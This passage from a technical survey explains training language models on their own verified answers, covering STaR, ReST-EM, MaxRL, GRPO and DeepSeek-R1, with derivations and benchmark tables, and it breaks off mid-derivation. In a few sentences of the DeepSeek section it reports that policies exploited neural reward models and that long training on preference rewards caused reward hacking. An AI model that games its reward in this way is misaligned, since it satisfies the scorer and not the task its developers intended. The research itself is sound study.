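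Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) dispute this slogan in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, arguing that SFT usually gets far less data than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt (eight in this study). GRPO raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem fell well short of this. SFT came close when it had as many correct answers as GRPO used (about 39,000), and matched GRPO when it had as many answers as GRPO used in total (about 138,000). SFT on the best mixture of answers, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, beat GRPO.

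About 70% of those 138,000 examples had wrong final answers, which would have earned no reward. Hou and colleagues suggest that these examples still contain useful intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets cover more of the rarer solution methods. The result still relied partly on reinforcement learning, because most of the best data came from a model that GRPO had already trained. Answer formatting may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, much worse than guessing, which suggests that the grader often could not extract an answer.

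### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. GRPO had a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings for each method to compare models with equal scores on the new task. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

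The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a small image experiment it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for the measures of weight change. For the language models it explained 71%.

Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model labels an image as 7 with 60% probability, 2 with 30% and 4 with 10%, and any even digit earns a reward. The nearest policy that always succeeds picks 2 with 75% probability and 4 with 25%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. SFT on examples that are all labelled 4 can also produce a model that always succeeds, but with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the nearest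 successful policy. Ordinary gradient steps would favour 2 somewhat more than that policy does, but even a model that always picked 2 would have a divergence of only 1.20.

Two further experiments show that the source of the data matters more than the algorithm. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and the two behaved alike. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. Penalties for wrong answers therefore can't explain the difference between GRPO and SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion and found that even approximately on-policy data reduce forgetting.

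Work from October 2026 mostly agrees. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a negligible loss of instruction following when they were trained further with reinforcement learning, so its remedy for forgetting had nothing to repair. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found more forgetting after SFT, but the amount depended on the source of the examples. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, whose own outputs are presumably more similar to the demonstrations. On the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen model trained with SFT outperformed those trained with reinforcement learning.

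## STaR and ReST-EM: training on a model's own correct answers

With filtered fine-tuning, a model can write its own SFT examples instead of relying on people or a stronger model, provided a program can check its answers. The improved model can then attempt the problems again. The check needs only a list of final answers or a set of software tests, which cost much less than written solutions. A person can also do the filtering by keeping only the outputs worth using, and the filter can apply to corrections of earlier mistakes instead of first answers.

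### The STaR loop

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. The researchers had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no written reasoning. They prompted the model with about ten worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, called a rationale, before each answer. The model always picked the most likely next token, so it made one attempt per question. Attempts with the right final answer became the training set. To limit overfitting, each round fine-tuned the original GPT-J rather than the latest version, and the fine-tuned model generated the next round's attempts.

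This loop stalls on questions that the model keeps getting wrong, because they never enter the training set. For those, STaR gives the model the right answer and prompts it for a rationale that leads there, a step called rationalization. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The training example leaves out this hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

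| Accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0%. Hints added 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions to the data but only 0.5% of the GSM8K ones, which probably explains why they helped so little on GSM8K. They helped most with adding long numbers. A single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to master each length before making progress on the next.

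The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 44% right, and about a third of the rationales that pass the filter come from lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes attempts more varied, made the results worse because faulty reasoning led to the right answer more often.

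"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" describes its method as an approximate policy gradient, since REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones ignores failed attempts, as STaR's filter does. The paper names two approximations in STaR, which picks the likeliest tokens instead of sampling and takes many training steps on each batch. Restarting each round from the original GPT-J is another, because from the second round on, a different model generated the training data.

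Rationalization can also be interpreted as approximate sampling. The ideal source of rationales for a hard question would be the model's own distribution of rationales, conditioned on ending in the right answer. Sampling from it directly could take thousands of attempts. Giving the model the answer as a hint takes fewer, but the model may then write a justification that it would never have used to find the answer.

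### ReST-EM: the same loop from expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived a similar loop, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation (EM). EM is a statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. Here the quantity to raise is the logarithm of the success rate. For one prompt, let $r(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 otherwise, so that $p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. This sum runs over every possible text, but any distribution $q$ over correct answers gives a lower bound:

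$$\log p = \log \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)}{q(y)} \;\geq\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)} = \log p - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*), \qquad q^*(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)}{p}.$$

The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

The E-step keeps the weights fixed and chooses the best $q$. The last expression is largest when $q = q^*$, which is the model's own output distribution restricted to correct answers. Sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones gives samples from exactly this distribution. The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and adjusts the weights to maximise $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which is SFT on the remaining answers.

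After the E-step, the bound equals $\log p$. The M-step can only raise the bound, so with unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, the average of $\log p$ over the training prompts never falls. In the earlier image example, the right labels 2 and 4 start with probabilities of 30% and 10%, which the E-step rescales to 75% and 25%. An exact M-step gives the model these new probabilities, so it succeeds every time after one round. Real training needs more rounds because the samples are finite and all the problems share the same weights.

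Singh and colleagues explain that ReST-EM generates its whole dataset with the model from the previous round before training starts, whereas a standard reinforcement learning algorithm keeps updating the policy and collects data with the latest version. Generating the data first is much easier to organise for a large model. Like STaR, ReST-EM then fine-tunes the original model. It samples answers at a temperature of 0.7 instead of taking the single most likely one, and it gives no hints, because early trials with hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

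Google DeepMind tested ReST-EM on PaLM 2 models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. For the larger model, drawing new samples after each round of training helped more than drawing extra samples from the original model. Its accuracy reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions.

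The models also learned more from their own solutions than from human ones. This held even when both training sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems, which fits the later finding that training on text close to a model's own output disrupts the model less. On APPS, however, a second round of training lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems.

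Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, later used a new set of 2,000 examples in every round, with one solution per question. Over four rounds, Gemma 2 2B's score on GSM8K rose from 41.9% to 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6%. As with self-judged training, most of the gain came in the first round, but here later rounds didn't undo it because the answer key was correct.

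### What function of the success rate goes up?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study algorithms that sample $M$ answers to a prompt, weight each answer according to which of the $M$ were right, and move the model along the weighted average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. They prove that the average update is the gradient of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly. The function $h$ depends only on the weighting rule and, for the usual rules, rises with $p$. Over many prompts, training performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(p)$.

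For REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$. For filtered fine-tuning that averages over the correct answers to each prompt, $h$ is nearly $\log p$. To see why, let $C$ be the set of correct answers, so that $p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Then

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in C\big].$$

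The third step uses $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, as in the derivation of REINFORCE. The fraction $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p$ is the probability of $y$ among correct answers, so the sum is an average over correct answers only. So a trainer who samples until they have collected a fixed number of correct answers, then runs one SFT step on them, follows the gradient of $\log p$ exactly.

Most trainers instead draw a fixed number of samples and skip the prompt if all are wrong. At least one is right with probability $1 - (1-p)^M$, and in that case the average update is $\nabla \log p$, so overall it is

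$$\big(1 - (1-p)^M\big)\, \nabla \log p = \frac{1 - (1-p)^M}{p}\, \nabla p.$$

With one sample ($M = 1$), the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 1, which gives the REINFORCE gradient. As $M$ grows, the factor approaches $1/p$, which gives the gradient of $\log p$.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If these averages were exact, its update would be $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$. Small groups, and the constant that implementations add to the denominator, change this function somewhat.

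The algorithms differ in how much they multiply $\nabla p$ for each prompt:

| Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 | 3.3 |
| Average over correct answers, 8 samples | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Logarithm | 2 | 10 |

With eight samples, the harder prompt yields at least one correct answer only 57% of the time, so its weight is 5.7 instead of 10. In the toy model, $\nabla p$ is smaller for the harder prompt, at 0.09 compared with 0.25 for the easier one. Under GRPO, the total push on $z$ is therefore 0.5 for the easier prompt and 0.3 for the harder one. Under the logarithm, it is 0.5 and 0.9, so only the logarithm gives the harder prompt the larger push.

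The function of the success rate that training maximizes depends on how the trainer assembles a batch. If the trainer pools the correct answers to all prompts and weights each answer equally, each prompt counts in proportion to its success rate, as in REINFORCE. If the trainer first averages over the correct answers to each prompt, training approximately maximizes the logarithm of the success rate.

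ReST-EM falls between the two. Its derivation starts from $\log p$, but its training objective pools the answers, with a cap of ten correct solutions per problem to keep easy problems from dominating. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with a 10% success rate contributes about three solutions, and one with a 50% success rate contributes ten instead of about sixteen. So at the first training step, the method roughly follows $p$ for problems with a success rate below 31% and $\log p$ for those above it, and hard problems don't get the extra weight that the logarithm would give them.

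The choice of $h$ matters when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. It doesn't change the best policy for a single prompt, or for many prompts if the network can solve them all, because all these functions are highest at $p = 1$. Suppose an update raises one success rate from 50% to 60% and lowers another from 10% to 5%. The total expected reward rises by 0.05, and the sum of GRPO's function over the two prompts rises by only 0.01. The sum of the logarithms falls by 0.51, so an algorithm that maximizes this sum would avoid the update.

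### MaxRL: expected reward as a first approximation

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the logarithm is the proper goal and expected reward only an approximation to it. Write pass@$k$ for the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which is $1 - (1-p)^k$. The standard series for the logarithm then gives

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

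The first term of the gradient is $\nabla$ pass@1 $= \nabla p$, the gradient of expected reward. The later terms increase the probability that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The $k$-th term is $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, so the weights on $\nabla p$ sum to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ at $p = 0.1$ and to $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ at $p = 0.5$. Keeping only the first term therefore reduces the gradient by a larger factor on harder prompts.

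Their method, MaxRL, changes one line of a standard program so that it divides by the number of successes, where REINFORCE divides by the number of samples. If a hard prompt has one correct answer among eight samples and an easier prompt has four, REINFORCE gives the correct answers a total weight of 1/8 for the hard prompt and 4/8 for the easier one. MaxRL gives them a total weight of 1 for each prompt. Because the number of successes varies with $p$, dividing by it moves weight towards hard prompts and changes the objective, whereas a constant divisor would only change the size of the step.

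This is the same average over correct answers as before. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with $N$ samples, its expected value is the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series. More samples make the REINFORCE update less noisy, and in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to $\log p$. Davis and Recht had earlier found the same truncated series in different notation.

The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the average reward to reduce noise and skips prompts without a success, which removes one more term. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same result and points out that MaxRL approaches $\log p$ only as the group grows. With eight samples, a prompt with $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 5.2, about half what $\log p$ would give it.

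Tajwar and colleagues tested this in four settings:

- **Image classification.** On ImageNet, a developer can compute the exact likelihood and compare. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial success rate.
- **Mazes.** A model with 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes. REINFORCE with a baseline did worse with 128 samples per maze than MaxRL did with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.
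- **A small fixed dataset.** A model with 360 million parameters trained on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data. GRPO and REINFORCE peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them after about 30 and kept improving.
- **Competition mathematics.** Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 problems, with 16 samples for each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at a single attempt. It also improved the chance of solving a problem in many attempts, relative to both GRPO and the original model, in 7 of 8 comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

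The results are consistent, but they cover fairly small models and only right-or-wrong rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian et al., 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards by treating every possible score as a pass mark and averaging over them.

### Is the logarithm a better goal?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better choice depends on the task.

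*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) offers a possible reason. Suppose the model can't yet tell a group of problems apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%, where a subtle condition applies. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy never answers B. The idealised GRPO function has the same optimum. The logarithm instead gives $0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.7$, so the model keeps producing B and can still learn when B is right. Statisticians call a score like this strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the true proportions.

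MaxRL preserves rare answers only if the group is large enough. With $N$ samples, maximizing its objective gives an answer zero probability if that answer is right for fewer than one problem in $N+1$ (one in nine for eight samples). Fan proves in general that MaxRL with a finite group suppresses uncommon answers.

Keeping B lowers accuracy. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while one that matches the true proportions, answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A majority vote would recover the 70% but require more samples.

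Fan's measurements of GRPO fit this account. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 51.4% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, up from 38.8%, but the share it solved in at least one of 16 attempts stayed at 83.6%. On harder competition problems, that share fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. But ReST-EM had improved PaLM 2-L at every number of attempts Singh and colleagues tried, so a model that trains on its own successes doesn't necessarily lose variety.

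### One loss for every stage of training

If reinforcement learning can follow $\nabla \log p$, it can share a loss function with ordinary text prediction. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, a paper from October 2026, write both as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Pretraining uses general text without prompts. Midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, uses more carefully chosen text. SFT uses prompts with written answers, and MaxRL uses the current model's correct answers, held fixed during each update. REINFORCE uses the same correct answers but weights each prompt by its success rate. The stages then differ only in their data, so a developer can mix them in any proportion at any time. The correct answers may also come from another model, but the update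 is then no longer the gradient of the current model's $\log p$.

Song and colleagues tested this by training a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles. In the usual staged order, the model trains on the text, then the solved puzzles, and then does reinforcement learning on new puzzles. Their unified runs mixed solved puzzles into the later part of pretraining and into reinforcement learning. The best unified runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. The unified runs also kept more general ability before reinforcement learning began. But staged training was more accurate at intermediate amounts of compute, and on puzzles of familiar sizes it often needed less compute to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

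A second experiment used realistic data and a model with 760 million parameters. Adding up to 5% of midtraining text during reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced forgetting of that text and left mathematics accuracy about the same or slightly lower, but programming accuracy fell. After all the models then trained on programming, those from the mixed runs were more accurate than the staged one. Song and colleagues found no mixture that was best for everything, and most of their runs had only one reinforcement learning task.

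They also compared objectives with 2% of midtraining text in the mix. REINFORCE was more accurate on mathematics with a single attempt, and MaxRL solved more problems when one correct answer in several attempts was enough. This result is less favourable to MaxRL than the earlier paper's, although the two teams overlap. It is what we would expect from the example with answers A and B.

### Reinforcement learning or likelihood fitting?

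Costello and colleagues write that their loop shows that self-improvement is possible "without RL", but elsewhere in the same paper they call the loop "an implicit RL formulation". Both descriptions are partly right.

The case for calling this reinforcement learning is that a verifier outside the model rewards the model's own attempts, and the average update raises the success rate. If someone reversed the verifier's verdicts, the loop would train the model to be wrong. The method also has the usual weakness of pursuing a reward, as when STaR rewards a lucky guess. Costello and colleagues defend this reading with a weaker argument, that penalising a wrong token has the same effect as rewarding the right one. In the toy model, the penalty gives an update of $p$ and the reward gives an update of $1-p$, which are equal only at $p = 0.5$.

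The case for calling this likelihood fitting is that the loss is the same as in SFT and the verifier only decides which texts enter the data. Tajwar and colleagues add that if a mathematics problem has one right final answer, $\log p$ is the log-likelihood of that answer, with its probability summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model to known answers. Davis and Recht object that $\log p$ has no natural maximum-likelihood interpretation when several answers count as correct. Their objection seems right for programs, since thousands of different programs may pass the same tests and no dataset identifies one of them as the answer.

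However, likelihood fitting normally uses a fixed dataset, whereas here the model's weights determine the data. Two copies of a model that start with different tendencies will train on different correct answers and may never converge. Calling the loop reinforcement learning makes this dependence obvious, but makes it easy to miss that $\log p$ is not an expected reward. The factor $1/p$ in its gradient changes with the weights, so no reward fixed in advance has the average of $\log p$ as its expected value.

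| | STaR | ReST-EM | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The question | The problem | The problem |
| Action | A rationale with its answer | A whole solution | A whole solution |
| Transition | None | None | None |
| Source of the reward | A match with the known answer | A match with the known answer, or software tests | A verifier |
| Source of the data | The previous round's model, with hints where it failed | The previous round's model | The current model |
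| Main assumptions | Right answers mostly come from sound reasoning | As in STaR; the old model's solutions are still worth copying | Fresh samples; some correct answer in the group |

The representation claim holds for all three methods. The objective claim holds in full only when $h(p) = p$. For the other functions, it holds for each prompt separately, because the prompt's objective rises with its expected reward, but it does not hold for the average over prompts. The update claim holds for MaxRL, which is a policy gradient with a different step size for each prompt. It fails for STaR and ReST-EM, which run many SFT steps on old samples and start each round from the original model.

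### When a batch gets old

The $h(p)$ result holds only if the verifier stays the same, the reward is 1 or 0 and comes at the end of the answer, the samples come from the current weights, and the success rate is above zero. Reusing a batch for many updates violates only the sampling condition. After the first update, the answers come from an older model, so the average update is no longer the gradient of any function of the current $p$.

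The EM bound still applies to filtered fine-tuning, so further steps on the same correct answers raise a lower bound on $\log p$ that was exact when the batch was new. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as fitting the correct part of the old model's output. Training is stable because this objective has a maximum, but it won't move the model beyond that maximum without new samples.

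Algorithms that also push down wrong answers lack this protection. With fresh samples, a wrong answer appears less often as its probability falls, so training pushes it down less. In a reused batch, the wrong answer stays in the data, and the loss can keep falling without limit as the answer's log-probability approaches minus infinity. Le Roux and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE badly damaged the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K as the data became older. Their method does not change the updates for right answers, but gives each wrong answer an importance weight of at most 1, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

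### Problems the model never solves

No choice of $h$ helps if the samples contain no correct answer. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight includes a correct answer less than 1% of the time. The logarithm would give this prompt a weight of 1,000, but the finite-sample version can give it at most 8. The success rate is rarely exactly zero, but it can easily be too low for a practical number of samples to include a correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues had this problem with GPT-2, which was too weak to get STaR started even on arithmetic.

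Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem with a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. They tried methods that reward intermediate steps, encourage variety or assign credit more finely, but the model learned from none of them. It did learn when they added easier versions of the task to the training set, with no change to the algorithm. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, success on the easier ones eventually led to some correct answers to the hard ones.

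Partial credit can serve a similar purpose. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it had never solved in full. Training on complete solutions alone failed. The paper first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, which gave the model something to improve, and then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, but it then learned to solve nearly all of them. The $h(p)$ result doesn't apply to the first phase because it depends on a right-or-wrong reward. The first phase also requires a task where a partial solution has some value.

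## DeepSeek-R1 and the GRPO algorithm

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which became the best-known example of training on right-or-wrong rewards. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a large pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned to solve mathematics, programming and logic problems without SFT beforehand. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the AIME 2024 competition during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. The starting model already solved some of these problems, so there were correct answers to reinforce.

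DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Some researchers argue that GRPO is really a form of fine-tuning, and others doubt that it gives a model new abilities.

### How GRPO works

PPO's value function is usually a network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only finished answers get a score. GRPO drops the value function and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. One round goes as follows:

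1. The current model, frozen as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a question.
2. A verifier or a reward model gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $\hat A_i$.
4. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage.
5. The trainer adjusts the weights to increase

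$$\sum_{i,\,t} \frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}\, \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ of every answer $i$. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's importance weight relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, clipped as in PPO.

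If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If seven were correct, the advantages would be +0.38 and −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

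PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts an estimate of it directly into the loss. For each token, the estimate is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$. The first and last terms cancel when averaged over the model's own samples, which leaves the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. However, differentiating the estimate with the samples held fixed gives $(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, whose average is the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This difference probably matters little at the coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

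### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. Fixed rules determined the reward. They checked the final answer or ran the program against test cases, and checked that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

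The model generated answers for 16 training steps at a time, so the last of these steps used answers from a version of the model that was 15 updates old. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not limit how far the model moved over the whole run.

R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, and the model began to check and revise its own reasoning, often after writing "wait". But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of readable examples, then applied GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. Next came filtered fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, according to Wang and colleagues, some of them unrelated to reasoning. A final round of GRPO included preference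 rewards, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. Because R1's training combined several methods, R1-Zero is the cleaner test of GRPO.

### The case for calling it fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that two choices make the reinforcement learning framework unnecessary. The state is just the list of tokens so far, which are the model's own past actions, and GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. Writing an answer then amounts to choosing one arm of a very large bandit, one token at a time, and GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples.

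Their derivation starts from the GRPO objective and simplifies it in stages:

| Step | Justification | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the KL term | Other studies found that it has little effect | The model can drift further from the reference model |
| Drop the clipping | Assume that every $\rho_{i,t}$ is within the permitted range | Nothing in the first update on a batch, when every $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 |
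| Move $\hat A_i$ outside the sum over tokens | All tokens of an answer have the same advantage | Nothing |
| Split the group into right and wrong answers | The reward is 1 or 0 | Nothing for R1-Zero's accuracy reward, but graded rewards no longer fit |
| Give right and wrong answers equal weight | None; this is a new method | The balance between easy and hard questions |

The second step is a smaller change than it seems. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so clipping could affect only tokens that had become more than 11 times as likely.

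With fresh samples, the first four steps leave the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\Big(\hat A^{+} \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \frac{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|} + \hat A^{-} \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}\Big)\Big].$$

The first sum is SFT on the correct answers, and the second is SFT in reverse on the wrong ones. In GRPO the weights $\hat A^{+}$ and $\hat A^{-}$ depend on how many answers in the group are correct. Samineni and colleagues replace them with the constants +0.5 and −0.5.

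### The experiments

They compared GRPO with three kinds of filtered fine-tuning: on right answers only, on wrong answers only (lowering their probability), and on both. All of them sampled five answers per question from the model in training. The tests were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The results for two Qwen-2.5 models were:

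| Accuracy | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 78.2% | 37.7% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without the KL term | 55.2% | 76.9% | 42.4% | 70.8% |
| Right answers only | 51.7% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right and wrong answers | 55.7% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 65.9% |

On GSM8K, GRPO and training on both kinds of answer perform practically equally. On Countdown, the larger model scores 5.5 points higher with GRPO. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of such a difference is around 2 points, so the gap is probably not just due to the choice of problems, though it could still reflect variation between training runs.

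Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B scored below 10% on GSM8K before training, 82.4% after GRPO and 83.7% after training on right and wrong answers. But *DeepSeekMath* reports 82.9% for the same model before reinforcement learning. Both methods probably just taught the model the answer format that the grader expected. This may also be why training on wrong answers alone works on GSM8K. If a model can already solve the problems, discouraging badly formatted answers may be enough. On Countdown, however, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raises the probability of other wrong answers.

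The methods also gave different results on a harder test. Samineni and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and then tested it on MATH-500. GRPO lowered its score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while training on right and wrong answers raised it to 49.4%. They call the second result "slightly higher", but a 15-point gap suggests that the two methods are not equivalent.

### Fine-tuning or REINFORCE?

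The conclusion has a more basic problem. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from a reward of 1 or 0 gives a weight of +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. If the samples come from the current model, this is REINFORCE with a constant baseline.

The remaining difference is that Samineni and colleagues leave out groups in which all five answers are right or all are wrong. A right answer then counts only if at least one of the other four is wrong, and vice versa. Leaving aside any division by length, the average update is

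$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - p^4) + (1 - (1-p)^4)\big]\, \nabla p,$$

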